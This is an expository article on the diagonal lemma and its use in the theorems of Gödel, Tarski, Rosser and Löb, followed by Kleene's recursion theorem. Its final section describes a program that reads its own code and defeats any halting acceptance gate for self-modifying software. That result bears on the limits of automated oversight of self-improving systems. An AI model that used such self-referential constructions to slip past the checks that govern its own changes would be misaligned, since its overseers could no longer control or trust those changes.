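# The diagonal lemma and the theorems of Gödel, Tarski and Löb

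## What the lemma says, how it is proved and who found it

The diagonal lemma is a theorem of mathematical logic about indirect self-reference in formal theories of arithmetic. For any property of numbers that the language of arithmetic can express, there is a sentence that the theory proves equivalent to the claim that the sentence's own code number has that property. Textbooks also call the lemma the diagonalization lemma, the self-reference lemma or the fixed-point lemma. It goes back to the early 1930s, when Kurt Gödel used one case of it to build an arithmetical sentence that his axioms could neither prove nor refute. Alfred Tarski's theorem that arithmetic cannot define its own truth rests on the same construction.

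### Formulas, proofs and codes

The language of arithmetic is small. It has a symbol 0, a symbol S for "the next number after", signs for addition, multiplication and equality, variables that range over 0, 1, 2 and so on, and some logical vocabulary: not (¬), and (∧), if … then (→), if and only if (↔), for all (∀), there exists (∃). A formula is any grammatical string of these. In ∃z(x = z + z), which means "x is even", the quantifier ∃ governs z and nothing governs x. So x is a *free variable*, and the formula is neither true nor false until x gets a value. Put in the *numeral* for 4, which is SSSS0, and the result is a sentence, in this case a true one. A formula F(x) with one free variable thus expresses a property of numbers, and F(4) is the sentence that 4 has it. (From here on, a number inside a formula is short for its numeral.)

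Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the standard axiom system for this language. Its axioms state that 0 is not the successor of any number, that different numbers have different successors, that sums and products follow the usual rules of calculation, and that induction holds for every property the language can express. A proof in PA is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by a fixed rule. A sentence is *provable* if it is the last formula in such a list, and *true* if it holds of the actual numbers 0, 1, 2, …. Every sentence provable in PA is true, but Gödel showed that some true sentences are not provable in PA. The dispute over who discovered the lemma depends on this distinction between truth and provability.

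The axioms of PA are only about numbers, so formulas have to be coded as numbers before they can be discussed in PA. One way is to number the symbols and use those numbers as exponents of successive primes. If 0 has the number 1 and = has the number 3, the formula 0 = 0 gets the code 2¹ × 3³ × 5¹ = 270, and factorizing 270 recovers the formula. The notation ⌜ψ⌝ denotes the code of ψ. With this coding, syntactic operations on formulas correspond to calculations on numbers, and the lemma needs only one such operation, substitution. Let Sub(x, z, y) be the arithmetical formula that holds when y is the code of the formula obtained by substituting the numeral for z into the formula with code x.

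Peter Smith, in *Expounding the First Incompleteness Theorem*, separates two things one might want from a formula like Sub. It *expresses* substitution if it is true of exactly the right numbers. It *captures* substitution if the theory also proves every correct case and refutes every incorrect one. The lemma needs capture, in a slightly strengthened form: whenever m is the code that substitution yields from a and b,

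PA proves ∀y[Sub(a, b, y) ↔ y = m].

PA can do this because substitution is a mechanical procedure that ends after finitely many steps, and its axioms are strong enough to prove that each step is correct. Checking this is routine but long, and it is most of the work in a full proof.

### The statement and the proof

*Diagonal lemma.* For every formula F(x) with one free variable there is a sentence ψ such that PA proves ψ ↔ F(⌜ψ⌝).

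Such a ψ is a *fixed point* of F. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma* gives the following proof.

1. Define B(x) as ∃y[F(y) ∧ Sub(x, x, y)]. In words: put the numeral for x into the formula whose code is x, and the code of the result has property F.
2. B(x) is itself a formula with one free variable, so it has a code. Call it k.
3. Let ψ be B(k), which written out is ∃y[F(y) ∧ Sub(k, k, y)].
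4. Ask which y satisfies Sub(k, k, y). It is the code of what results from putting the numeral for k into the formula with code k. The formula with code k is B(x), so the result is B(k), and B(k) is ψ. Since PA captures substitution, PA proves ∀y[Sub(k, k, y) ↔ y = ⌜ψ⌝].
5. Replace Sub(k, k, y) in ψ by y = ⌜ψ⌝. PA then proves that ψ is equivalent to ∃y[F(y) ∧ y = ⌜ψ⌝], which is just a long way of writing F(⌜ψ⌝).

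The proof does not use induction, and it works in much weaker systems than PA. The lemma is called "diagonal" because of the double x in Sub(x, x, y). In a table with formulas down the side and numbers along the top, each cell contains the sentence that results from applying that row's formula to that column's number. The construction uses only the cells where a formula is applied to its own code. These cells form the diagonal, as in Georg Cantor's older argument that no list contains all the real numbers.

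Many logicians find the proof easy to check and hard to see through. Salehi (2020), in *Tarski's Undefinability Theorem and Diagonal Lemma*, collects their complaints, among them Vann McGee's remark that it has "a rabbit-out-of-a-hat quality for everyone". An English version, which MIT OpenCourseWare's *Self-reference Theorem* takes from the philosopher W. V. Quine, helps a good deal. Consider this variation on it:

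"contains eighteen words when preceded by its own quotation" contains eighteen words when preceded by its own quotation.

The phrase has nine words and occurs twice, so the sentence is true. If "eighteen" were changed to "nineteen", it would be false. Either way, the sentence refers to itself without using the words "this sentence". The phrase corresponds to B(x), its quotation to the numeral for k, and the complete sentence to B(k). In arithmetic we cannot form a sentence by putting a noun phrase next to a verb phrase, so the formal proof replaces a variable with a numeral instead.

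### A worked example, and how much self-reference there is

Let F be "is even", and suppose that B(x) has the code 1000 and B(1000) has the code 5764. These codes are invented, because real ones would run to thousands of digits and the prime-power scheme above gives only even codes, which would make the example trivial.

The fixed point ψ is the sentence ∃y[y is even ∧ Sub(1000, 1000, y)], which means that some even number is the code of the result of putting the numeral for 1000 into formula number 1000. That formula is B(x), so the result is B(1000), whose code is 5764. Since 5764 is even, ψ is true, and PA proves ψ by the same calculation. PA also proves F(5764), the statement that 5764 is even. Any two theorems are provably equivalent, so PA proves ψ ↔ F(5764). If the code had been 5765, PA would have refuted both sides and still proved the equivalence.

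This fixed point is uninteresting, as most are. Every theorem with an even code is a fixed point of "is even", and so is every refutable sentence with an odd code. The sentence 0 = 0, which has code 270, is one without any construction. Whenever PA can settle by calculation which numbers have F, PA proves or refutes the fixed point. Gödel's choice of F, "is not the code of a provable sentence", is interesting because no method of calculation settles it for every number.

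The example also shows why the construction is not circular. We first write down B(x) without mentioning ψ, then work out the code of B(x) and make the substitution. ψ exists and has a code only after this last step. Luo and Xu (2026) make the same point in *Self-Reference and Relative Incompleteness*, crediting it to earlier work. They say that the procedure is a finite substitution and that no sentence enters into its own definition.

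ψ also does not contain the numeral for its own code. It contains the numeral for 1000, and 5764 is the result of carrying out the instruction. Under the usual codings, no sentence can contain the numeral for its own code. The numeral for n has n + 1 symbols, so a sentence containing it has more than n + 1 symbols, and the prime-power code of a string that long is larger than 2ⁿ, hence larger than n. The lemma gives only a provable equivalence between ψ and a claim about ψ's code, and as 0 = 0 shows, unrelated sentences can be equivalent. The looser phrase "ψ says of itself that it has F" therefore overstates the lemma.

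With an unusual enough coding, a sentence can literally contain its own code. *On the Invariance of Gödel's Second Theorem with regard to Numberings* (2018) uses a numbering in which, for every formula A(x), there is a number k such that the sentence A(k) has the code k. Under that numbering the lemma is trivial, because if ψ is F(k), then ψ ↔ F(⌜ψ⌝) is F(k) ↔ F(k). The paper then extends the result to every acceptable numbering, using a formula that translates one set of codes into the other. This gives a proof of the lemma that avoids most of the usual work of expressing substitution in arithmetic.

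### Stronger forms

Several strengthenings are in common use. The *parametric* form allows F a second variable z and gives a formula ψ(z) such that

PA proves ψ(z) ↔ F(⌜ψ(z)⌝, z).

Here ⌜ψ(z)⌝ is one fixed number, the code of the formula with its variable still open. In the *uniform* form the code changes with the value of z:

PA proves ψ(z) ↔ F(⌜ψ(ż)⌝, z),

where the dot indicates that the numeral for the current value of z has gone in. So ψ(3) is equivalent to a claim about the code of ψ(3), ψ(4) to a claim about the code of ψ(4), and PA proves all of this in one general statement. The uniform form follows from the parametric one if one applies the latter to ∃y[F(y, z) ∧ Sub(x, z, y)].

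The *simultaneous* form takes two formulas F and G and gives two sentences that refer to each other:

PA proves ψ ↔ F(⌜χ⌝) and χ ↔ G(⌜ψ⌝).

This too follows from the basic lemma. Let g be the code of G(x), and apply the lemma to the formula ∃y[F(y) ∧ Sub(g, x, y)], which holds of a number x when the code of the sentence G(x) satisfies F. The fixed point ψ is then provably equivalent to F(⌜G(⌜ψ⌝)⌝). Let χ be the sentence G(⌜ψ⌝). Then ψ is provably equivalent to F(⌜χ⌝), and χ is trivially equivalent to G(⌜ψ⌝).

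The *strong* form replaces the equivalence with an equation. It gives a term t, that is, an expression that names a number, such that

the theory proves t = ⌜F(t)⌝.

The sentence F(t) then contains a name for its own code, though the name is a description and not a numeral. If the language has a function symbol sub for substitution, let p be the code of F(sub(x, x)) and let t be sub(p, p). Plain PA has no such symbol. Its terms without variables are built only from 0, S, addition and multiplication. Such a term with n symbols names a number below 2ⁿ, while any sentence containing it has a prime-power code above 2ⁿ, so the term can't name that sentence's code. Systems with a symbol for every function that simple recursion can define have the strong form. The system Gödel lectured on at Princeton in 1934 also had it, since, as Smith notes, that system had an operator for "the least number such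 that", which can be used in place of sub.

### Who found it

Gödel's 1931 paper applies the construction to one property, unprovability. As Smith reconstructs it, Gödel starts from the relation that holds between m and n when m does *not* code a proof of the sentence that results from putting the numeral for n into formula number n. He forms the formula "every m stands in this relation to y", takes its code p, and puts the numeral for p in place of y. These are the steps from B(x) to k to B(k). He did not remark that the construction would work equally well for any other property. Smith adds that even in the 1934 lectures, where the argument is much easier to follow, Gödel never wrote down the equivalence between his sentence and the claim that it is unprovable, although this would have taken only one more line.

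The general form of the lemma is usually credited to Rudolf Carnap. Gaifman (2004) describes the fixed-point theorem as "first stated by Carnap in 1934", and Salehi (2020) is titled *On the Diagonal Lemma of Gödel and Carnap*. The source is section 35 of Carnap's *The Logical Syntax of Language*, published in German in 1934. Carnap states there that for every syntactical property one can construct a sentence that attributes the property to itself, "whether rightly or wrongly". To construct it, he takes the formula for the property, replaces its variable with a term for "the result of substituting x into x", computes the code b of the new formula, and substitutes b for x. He concludes that the resulting sentence, on its intended interpretation, *means* that it has the property.

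Smith argues that this falls short of the lemma. Carnap showed that for any F there is a sentence γ such that γ ↔ F(⌜γ⌝) is *true*. The lemma states that the theory *proves* this equivalence, which Carnap neither states nor proves. He did not need it, because his argument for incompleteness in section 36 relies on truth and interpretation throughout. Salehi calls the two versions the semantic and the syntactic diagonal lemma.

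When Smith raised the matter on a logic mailing list, Harry Deutsch (2012), in *The Diagonalization Lemma (historical qn)*, suggested that Gödel's completeness theorem might close the gap. The theorem states that a first-order theory (one whose variables range only over its basic objects, here numbers) proves every sentence that holds in all its models, which are the structures that satisfy its axioms. Three days later Deutsch withdrew the suggestion, but he revived it within hours because a well-known textbook proof of the lemma uses completeness. He finally concluded that Carnap had proved the lemma and at most left out the appeal to the completeness theorem.

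The reply fails as it stands. The ordinary numbers are only one of PA's many models, so an equivalence can be true in them without being provable in PA. For example, let F(x) be x = x, which holds of everything, and let γ be a true sentence that PA cannot prove. Then γ ↔ F(⌜γ⌝) is true, since both sides are. But PA proves the right-hand side, so if it proved the equivalence it would also prove γ. By the completeness theorem, the equivalence is therefore false in some model of PA, which is the opposite of what Deutsch wanted. Truth in the ordinary numbers guarantees only that the equivalence is *consistent* with PA, and Salehi treats that as a separate and weaker result, the weak diagonal lemma.

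For Carnap's sentence, unlike an arbitrary γ, the equivalence is provable because the theory captures substitution (step 4 of the proof above). It follows that the equivalence holds in every model, and one can then either cite completeness to conclude that a proof exists or write the proof down. Completeness can replace the logic at the end of the proof, but not the arithmetic before it. A further problem with reading completeness into Carnap is that Deutsch assumed a first-order theory, whereas Carnap's Language II also has variables for properties of numbers. Carnap calls the logically valid sentences of that language "analytic", and section 36 gives an analytic sentence that cannot be proved in the language, so the book contains a counterexample to completeness for his own notion of truth.

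The same pages support a better defence of Carnap. He uses the principle that an analytic sentence is provable if it is also "definite", roughly one that a bounded calculation can check. The equation between his substitution term and the numeral for the finished sentence's code is such a sentence. So Language II proves the equation, and the equivalence follows by substituting equals for equals. Carnap needed only two more lines to reach the lemma, but he did not write them. Smith is therefore right about the wording, though he concedes that the missing step is very small.

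Gödel's acknowledgement fits this reading. By Smith's account, Gödel's Princeton lectures credit Carnap with the semantic version, the observation that for any property F there is a sentence that is true if and only if its code has F. Gödel immediately uses it to show that arithmetic cannot express arithmetical truth, and that proof only needs the equivalence to be true. Gödel did not need to assume the completeness theorem to credit Carnap with this version, though Deutsch supposed that he "probably assumed" it.

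J. Barkley Rosser is the best candidate for the discoverer of the provable version. According to the chronology in Smorynski's *Fifty Years of Self-Reference in Arithmetic* (1981), Gödel had the single instance in 1931, Rosser made the lemma for sentences explicit in 1939, Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Solomon Feferman gave the uniform form in 1960, and Richard Montague gave the parametric form in 1962. Carnap is not on the list. Smorynski admits that his search was cursory. He was struck by how slowly the result surfaced, since several standard logic textbooks still did not state it half a century after Gödel's paper.

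## Gödel, Tarski and Löb: one lemma applied to three formulas

Most fixed points, like the one for "is even", are uninteresting, but Gödel, Tarski and Löb each worked with a formula whose fixed point can be used to prove a theorem. Two of the three formulas concern provability, so the first step is to express provability in arithmetic.

Proofs have codes, just as formulas do. Let Prf(y, x) be the formula that holds when y codes a proof of the sentence with code x. Checking a proof is mechanical, so PA captures this relation, as it does substitution. Let Prov(x) be ∃y Prf(y, x), meaning that the sentence with code x has a proof. We write □P for Prov(⌜P⌝). PA does not capture Prov. One successful check shows that a sentence has a proof, but no finite number of failed checks shows that it has none.

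### "x is not provable"

Let F(x) be ¬Prov(x). The lemma gives a sentence G such that PA proves G ↔ ¬□G.

Suppose PA proves G. Then some number m codes the proof, and PA proves Prf(m, ⌜G⌝) by calculation, so PA proves □G. From G and the equivalence G ↔ ¬□G, PA also proves ¬□G, which makes PA inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, G has no proof, and G is true because it is equivalent to the statement that G has no proof.

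Now suppose PA proves ¬G. Then PA proves □G, the statement that some number codes a proof of G. If PA is consistent, no number does, and PA refutes Prf(0, ⌜G⌝), Prf(1, ⌜G⌝), Prf(2, ⌜G⌝) and so on. A theory can prove that some number has a property, refute the claim for each number in turn, and still be consistent, because a proof is finite and can use only finitely many of these refutations.

Gödel excluded this by assumption. A theory is *ω-consistent* if there is no formula A(x) for which it proves ∃x A(x) and also proves ¬A(0), ¬A(1), ¬A(2), … (Cheng 2020, *Current Research on Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*). If PA is ω-consistent, it does not prove ¬G either. This is the first incompleteness theorem, and the same argument works for any ω-consistent extension of PA whose axioms a mechanical procedure can recognise.

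PA satisfies the assumption of ω-consistency, because it proves only true sentences and any such theory is ω-consistent. The assumption matters because Gödel wanted a theorem about formal systems in general. Smith points out that the 1931 paper has two such theorems. The informal one, in the introduction, assumes that the system can express the proof relation and proves only truths. Then G cannot be provable, so it is true, and its negation is false and also unprovable. The official theorem requires the system to capture the proof relation, not just express it, but replaces the assumption of truth with ω-consistency, which depends only on what the system proves. Gödel only sketched the argument for capture, so by Smith's account the paper contains everything needed for a full proof of the informal theorem but not of the official one.

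In 1936 Rosser removed ω-consistency by changing the formula. Let neg(x) be the code of the negation of the sentence with code x, and let F(x) be

∀y[Prf(y, x) → ∃z < y Prf(z, neg(x))].

Rosser's fixed point R is provably equivalent to the claim that for every proof of R there is a proof of ¬R with a smaller code. The only assumption is that PA is consistent.

- If PA proves R, let k code the proof. PA then proves that some z below k codes a proof of ¬R. But ¬R has no proof, and PA can refute Prf(z, ⌜¬R⌝) for each of the finitely many z below k. That is a contradiction.
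- If PA proves ¬R, let k code that proof. PA then proves that some y codes a proof of R with no proof of ¬R below it. Such a y can be at most k, because k codes a proof of ¬R. But R has no proof, and PA can refute Prf(y, ⌜R⌝) for each y from 0 to k, again a contradiction.

The bound k repairs the argument because, with Rosser's comparison of codes, PA has to rule out only finitely many numbers, instead of the infinitely many in Gödel's second case.

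### "x is not true"

Suppose the language of arithmetic had a formula True(x) such that True(⌜P⌝) ↔ P was true for every sentence P of that language. Applying the lemma to ¬True(x) gives a sentence λ for which λ ↔ ¬True(⌜λ⌝) is true. But λ ↔ True(⌜λ⌝) is also true by assumption, so True(⌜λ⌝) holds exactly when it does not. This is a contradiction, so no such formula exists.

By Tarski's theorem, the set of codes of all true sentences of arithmetic is not definable in the language of arithmetic. Truth is definable there for some restricted classes of sentences. For sentences without quantifiers it reduces to calculation, and for each n there is an arithmetical formula that defines truth for sentences with at most n alternations of ∀ and ∃, though no single formula works for every n. A richer language can define truth for all arithmetical sentences. One such language adds a new predicate True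 to arithmetic, with the axiom True(⌜P⌝) ↔ P for each sentence P of the *old* language. The lemma still produces the liar sentence λ, but λ now contains the new symbol, so none of the axioms applies to it and the contradiction does not arise. The richer language still cannot define truth for all its own sentences.

Tarski's theorem also has a version about proof, which states that no consistent theory extending PA proves True(⌜P⌝) ↔ P for every sentence P of its own language. The derivation is the same, with "PA proves" in place of "is true".

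According to Smith, Tarski wrote the monograph in 1931 and added this argument as it was going to press, after seeing Gödel's paper. Gödel's 1931 letters to Paul Bernays suggest that Gödel already had the result. Smith also notes that incompleteness follows from it, a consequence Tarski did not draw. Arithmetic can define provability in PA but not arithmetical truth, so the two cannot coincide. Since PA proves only truths, some truth is unprovable in PA, though the argument does not produce an example.

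### Henkin's question and "if x is provable then P"

Let F(x) be Prov(x), the formula that Gödel had negated, so that the fixed point H satisfies H ↔ □H. In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked whether PA proves H. Gödel's reasoning does not answer this, because H is true if it has a proof and false otherwise, and both cases look coherent. Some fixed points of Prov are provable, such as 0 = 0, since PA proves both 0 = 0 and □(0 = 0).

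Martin Löb answered it in 1955 with a more general theorem. The proof uses three facts about □, the *derivability conditions*:

- D1. If PA proves P, then PA proves □P.
- D2. PA proves □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q).
- D3. PA proves □P → □□P.

D1 holds because PA can check any actual proof. D2 holds because a proof of P → Q followed by a proof of P becomes a proof of Q with one more line. D3 is D1 carried out inside PA, and proving it takes most of the effort.

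*Löb's theorem.* If PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.

Let F(x) be Prov(x) → P, and let ψ be its fixed point. PA proves each of the following lines.

1. ψ ↔ (□ψ → P), by the diagonal lemma.
2. □(ψ → (□ψ → P)), from 1 by D1.
3. □ψ → □(□ψ → P), from 2 by D2.
4. □ψ → (□□ψ → □P), from 3 by D2.
5. □ψ → □□ψ, by D3.
6. □ψ → □P, from 4 and 5.
7. □P → P, by hypothesis.
8. □ψ → P, from 6 and 7.
9. ψ, from 8 and 1.
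10. □ψ, from 9 by D1.
11. P, from 8 and 10.

Henkin's sentence H satisfies the hypothesis of Löb's theorem, because H ↔ □H implies □H → H. So PA proves H, and the provable sentences are the only fixed points of Prov.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves the conditional "if PA proves P, then P" only when it proves P itself. This is strange because everyone who accepts PA accepts the conditional for every P. For example, PA cannot prove the strengthened finite Ramsey theorem, a true statement about colourings of finite sets, so it also cannot prove that if PA proves this statement, then the statement holds.

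Let P be the contradiction 0 = 1. The conditional □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is then equivalent to ¬□(0 = 1). This sentence, written Con(PA), states that PA is consistent. If PA proved Con(PA), then by Löb's theorem it would prove 0 = 1. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove Con(PA). This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which he announced in October 1930. According to Cheng, Gödel promised a detailed proof but never published one, and the first appeared in a monograph by David Hilbert and Paul Bernays. Löb's theorem also follows from the second incompleteness theorem. If PA proves □P → P for some sentence P, then PA with the extra axiom ¬P proves ¬□P, which amounts to the consistency of the extended theory. By the second theorem, the extended theory is inconsistent, so PA proves P.

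The second theorem also shows that Gödel needed more than consistency for the first. Let T be PA plus the false axiom ¬Con(PA). T is consistent, since otherwise PA would prove Con(PA). But T proves that PA is inconsistent, and therefore that T, which contains PA, is inconsistent. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so T proves that its Gödel sentence has a proof, and thereby refutes that sentence. Cheng shows that a theory S does not refute its Gödel sentence G exactly when S together with Con(S) is consistent. This is because S proves G ↔ Con(S), so it refutes G if and only if it refutes Con(S). The condition is much weaker than ω-consistency.

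Both the second theorem and Löb's depend on which formula stands for "provable". Rosser's formula holds of x when some number codes a proof of x and no smaller number codes a proof of its negation. If PA is consistent, exactly the same sentences satisfy this formula and Prov. Yet PA proves that 0 = 1 does not satisfy Rosser's formula, which the second theorem rules out for Prov. Some number k codes a proof of ¬(0 = 1), so a proof of 0 = 1 could meet Rosser's condition only if its code were at most k, and PA can check those codes one at a time. Rosser's formula must therefore violate D2 or D3.

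The proof of Löb's theorem resembles Curry's paradox, which concerns the sentence C, "if C is true, then A". If we assume C, then C → A holds, and so does A. This proves C → A without the assumption. But C → A is C itself, so A follows, for any sentence A. Yanofsky gives this argument under the name "Löb's paradox" in *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points*, and suspects that the lemma needs some restriction on the formulas it accepts. No restriction is needed, because the argument applies the lemma to "if the sentence with code x is true, then A", and Tarski's theorem shows that arithmetic has no such formula. With provability in place of truth, the formula exists, but the step from □P to P is no longer automatic, so line 7 has to assume it.

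### Proofs that avoid the lemma

Every derivation so far began with a self-referential sentence. Logicians have often looked for proofs that avoid one, partly because the diagonal lemma seems like a trick. Two results by Salehi help us judge what such proofs achieve.

The semantic version of the lemma, which Carnap stated, is equivalent to Tarski's theorem. We have already derived the theorem from the lemma. For the converse, take any formula F. By Tarski's theorem, ¬F does not define truth, so ¬F(⌜θ⌝) ↔ θ is false for some sentence θ. The two sides therefore have opposite truth values, so F(⌜θ⌝) ↔ θ is true and θ is a fixed point of F. This proof doesn't use self-substitution, but it also doesn't show which sentence θ is.

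The same reasoning connects the version of Tarski's theorem about proof with the weak diagonal lemma, in which the equivalence is only consistent with the theory. Salehi shows that the weak lemma is enough for Rosser's theorem. If the equivalence for Rosser's formula is added to PA as an axiom, the two cases above work as before, because the rest of each case is finite calculation that PA can already do. The weak lemma is not enough for Gödel's formula. The sentence 0 ≠ 0 meets the lemma's requirement, because ¬□(0 ≠ 0) ↔ 0 ≠ 0 is consistent with PA, as both sides are false in the theory T above. But PA refutes 0 ≠ 0, so this "Gödel sentence" is not independent.

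One proof of Tarski's theorem that claims to be diagonal-free starts from Berry's paradox, about "the least number not definable in fewer than" a given number of words. If arithmetic could define truth, it could also define "some formula shorter than n symbols is true of x and of nothing else". Let ℓ be the length of the formula "x is the least number that no formula shorter than n defines". Substituting 6ℓ for n gives a new formula that, written economically, has little more than 5ℓ symbols, so it is shorter than 6ℓ. Only finitely many formulas are that short, so there is a least number that none of them defines. But the new formula is one of them and defines that number, which is a contradiction. A second proof constructs a function that eventually exceeds every definable function. If truth were definable, this function would be definable too, so it would have to exceed itself.

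By Salehi's equivalence, adding the step about negating a biconditional turns either argument into a proof of the semantic lemma. So "diagonal-free" describes only how the theorem is proved, since anyone who proves Tarski's theorem has shown that fixed points exist. A diagonal-free proof can still involve self-reference. The Berry formula contains a bound on its own length, which is much less information than its full code but is still a fact about itself. Salehi also leaves open whether the proof is free of circularity.

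Any two theorems are trivially equivalent, so proving them equivalent means little in a theory where both hold. In *A Reunion of Gödel, Tarski, Carnap, and Rosser*, Salehi (2022) therefore works over a theory so weak that the theorems can fail. Its language has addition, order and a symbol for the operation that takes the code of a sentence to the code of its negation, but no multiplication. Over this theory, suitable forms of Gödel's, Tarski's and Rosser's theorems and of the diagonal lemma all imply one another. In this form of the lemma, for each formula F there are finitely many sentences such that the theory proves that at least one of them is a fixed point of F.

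All four can also fail together. Truth in this small language is decidable, so one can compute a coding that gives even codes to the true sentences and odd codes to the false ones. Then "x is even" defines truth, and "x is odd" has no fixed point. The paper also adapts a proof of incompleteness by Gregory Chaitin about the shortest program that outputs a given number. That proof doesn't need the diagonal lemma either, but it does need a program that refers to its own index. Kleene's recursion theorem, the lemma's counterpart for programs, provides one.

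### Lawvere's theorem

In 1969 F. William Lawvere isolated the step that these arguments share. He stated it in the language of category theory, but Yanofsky restates it for sets, as does Higuchi (2026) in *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem*.

Suppose the rows and columns of a table are both labelled by the members of a set A, and each cell contains a member of a set B. Let E(a, x) be the entry in row a and column x. Each row is then a map from A to B.

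*Theorem.* If every map from A to B is a row of the table, then every map g from B to B has a fixed point, a member b of B with g(b) = b.

To prove it, we apply g to each diagonal entry, which gives the map h(x) = g(E(x, x)). By assumption, h is some row a, so E(a, x) = g(E(x, x)) for every x. Setting x = a gives E(a, a) = g(E(a, a)).

Cantor's theorem is the case where B is {0, 1} and g swaps 0 and 1. This g has no fixed point, so every table of 0s and 1s omits some map from A to {0, 1}. For instance, if the rows are 010, 110 and 001, the diagonal is 011, and swapping its digits gives 100, which is not one of the rows. Each map from A to {0, 1} picks out a subset of A, so there is no way to label every subset of A with its own member of A.

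The same argument rules out every B with two or more members, since each such B has a map to itself that moves every member. Higuchi concludes that among plain sets the theorem's assumption holds only when A is nonempty and B has exactly one member. To get useful fixed points, one has to require fewer maps to be rows. Yanofsky observes that the proof needs only one map, h, to be a row.

To fit the diagonal lemma into this scheme, let the set A consist of the formulas with one free variable and the set B of the sentences, and let the entry in row φ and column θ be φ(⌜θ⌝). Let g take each sentence σ to F(⌜σ⌝). Then h takes θ to F(⌜θ(⌜θ⌝)⌝), and the row for h is the formula B(x) from the proof of the lemma. The fixed point is the diagonal entry B(⌜B(x)⌝), which is ψ.

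This argument has a gap. The row B(x) agrees with h only up to provable equivalence, so B has to treat provably equivalent sentences as the same. Then g must send equivalent sentences to equivalent sentences, and in general it doesn't. For example, let F(x) be "x = 270". The sentences 0 = 0 and S0 = S0 are both theorems and so equivalent, but only the first has the code 270. F is true of the first code and false of the second, so g has no single value for the two sentences. Yanofsky's proof of the lemma takes this step without comment. Higuchi warns against it and proves the lemma directly from codes.

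The gap does not affect every use of the lemma. If PA proves σ ↔ τ, then by D1 and D2 it proves □σ ↔ □τ, so Gödel's formula and Löb's both respect equivalence. Tarski's hypothetical truth formula does too, and Lawvere's argument applies to all three as it stands. Rosser's formula may not respect equivalence, because it compares the codes of particular proofs.

Ikeda's master's thesis, *Gödel coding on fibrations and geminal categories* (June 2026), repairs the general scheme by building codes into it. A *code structure* provides a code for each expression, an operation on codes that matches substitution, and an operation that takes the code of an expression to the code of the term naming that code. Equivalent expressions may have different codes. Under a condition that corresponds to the naming of h, Ikeda proves that for every property P of codes there is an X equivalent to P(⌜X⌝). The diagonal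 lemma and a version of Cantor's theorem are both instances of this result. Lawvere's equation g(b) = b has no place for the brackets ⌜ ⌝. Ikeda thinks this is why it works well for impossibility results such as Tarski's but does not seem to give fixed points like those of the lemma.

Löb's theorem is also an instance, though an odd one, because its usual proof uses the fixed-point theorem twice. The first use is the diagonal lemma in line 1, and the second is the derivation of P from it. Ikeda concedes that the second use is only an elementary calculation with □. A more serious limit is that the framework requires substitution to be associative, so that the grouping of successive substitutions doesn't affect the result. Logical formulas satisfy this, but the source code of typical programming languages may not. Ikeda agrees with the computer scientist G. A. Kavvos that a full account of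 codes will need looser structures than ordinary categories.

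## Agents that reason about themselves: prediction and trust in successors

Programs have codes too, and the substitution behind the diagonal lemma works for them almost unchanged. The logician Stephen Kleene published this result in 1938.

*Second recursion theorem.* For every computable function Q(x, y) there is a program p that, on every input y, computes Q(p, y).

For any program Q that takes a program's code and an input, some program p computes from each input what Q computes from p's own code and that input. The letter p stands for both the program and its code. If Q runs forever on p's code and some input, p also runs forever on that input.

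For the proof, let s(x, z) be the code of the program obtained from the two-input program x by fixing its first input at z. Fixing an input is a mechanical edit, like putting a numeral into a formula, so s is computable. The two proofs then run in parallel:

| Diagonal lemma | Recursion theorem |
|---|---|
| Start from a formula F(y). | Start from a computable function Q(x, y). |
| B(x): the result of putting x into formula x has F. | Program d: on inputs x and y, compute Q(s(x, x), y). |
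| Take the code k of B(x). | Take the code of this program, also written d. |
| Let ψ be B(k). | Let p be s(d, d). |
| PA proves ψ ↔ F(⌜ψ⌝). | On input y, p computes Q(p, y). |

The last line on the right holds because p is d with its first input fixed at d. On input y, p computes Q(s(d, d), y), and s(d, d) is p. The program p contains d and calculates its own text from d rather than containing that text, just as ψ does not contain the numeral for its own code.

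If Q(x, y) is simply x, then p prints its own source code. Such a program is a *quine*, after the philosopher whose quotation sentence appeared above. This one, in the language Python, is a slightly shortened version of an example from Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*:

```
c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)
```

The text between the outer quotation marks is a template. The final instruction replaces %r in the template with a quoted copy of the template and turns %% into %. The output is the line above.

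Zhang and colleagues also use the theorem to get a program that simulates itself for a fixed number of steps T. They say the theorem would not apply without this limit. Kleene's form does apply without it, but the resulting program would start a copy of itself, which would start another copy, and none would ever produce an output. With the limit, the program simulates only the beginning of its own run. Simulating a step takes at least one step, so the simulation stops while the simulated copy is still simulating, and the program cannot use it to find out what it will do.

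### A program that contradicts its predictor

No prediction method is right about every program that uses it to predict itself, even if the method analyses code instead of running it. Let H be any program that takes the code of a program x and an input y, always halts, and outputs 0 or 1 as its forecast of what x outputs on y. Define Q(x, y) to be 1 if H(x, y) = 0, and 0 otherwise. The recursion theorem gives a program p that outputs Q(p, y) on every input y, by obtaining its own code, running H on that code and y, and outputting the opposite of the forecast. Since H always halts, so does p, and H is wrong about p on every input.

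This is Tarski's argument with "H forecasts that x outputs 1" in place of "x is true". Tarski concluded that the truth formula does not exist, but H does exist, so the conclusion here is that H's forecast is wrong.

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, apply the construction to software that proposes changes to itself and has an automatic gate to accept or reject them. The current program outputs 0 on a test input, and a replacement counts as an improvement if it outputs 1. The construction gives a candidate that runs the gate on its own code, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. So every gate that always halts either accepts a candidate that is not an improvement or rejects one that is. They formalised the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. They acknowledge that the result is close to Henry Rice's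 1953 theorem that no program decides any non-trivial property of what programs compute. Their proof adds an explicit candidate that defeats the gate.

So no predictor that always halts is right about every program that can run it. A second predictor can still get p right by running it and reporting the output, though another program contradicts that predictor in the same way. H may also be right about every program that does not consult it.

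Suppose a gate scores each candidate by simulating it for T steps. Running the gate takes more than T steps, so a candidate that has to run the gate cannot finish in time. It scores 0, and the gate is right to reject it. The contrary program therefore shows only that predicting every program with a given deadline takes longer than that deadline.

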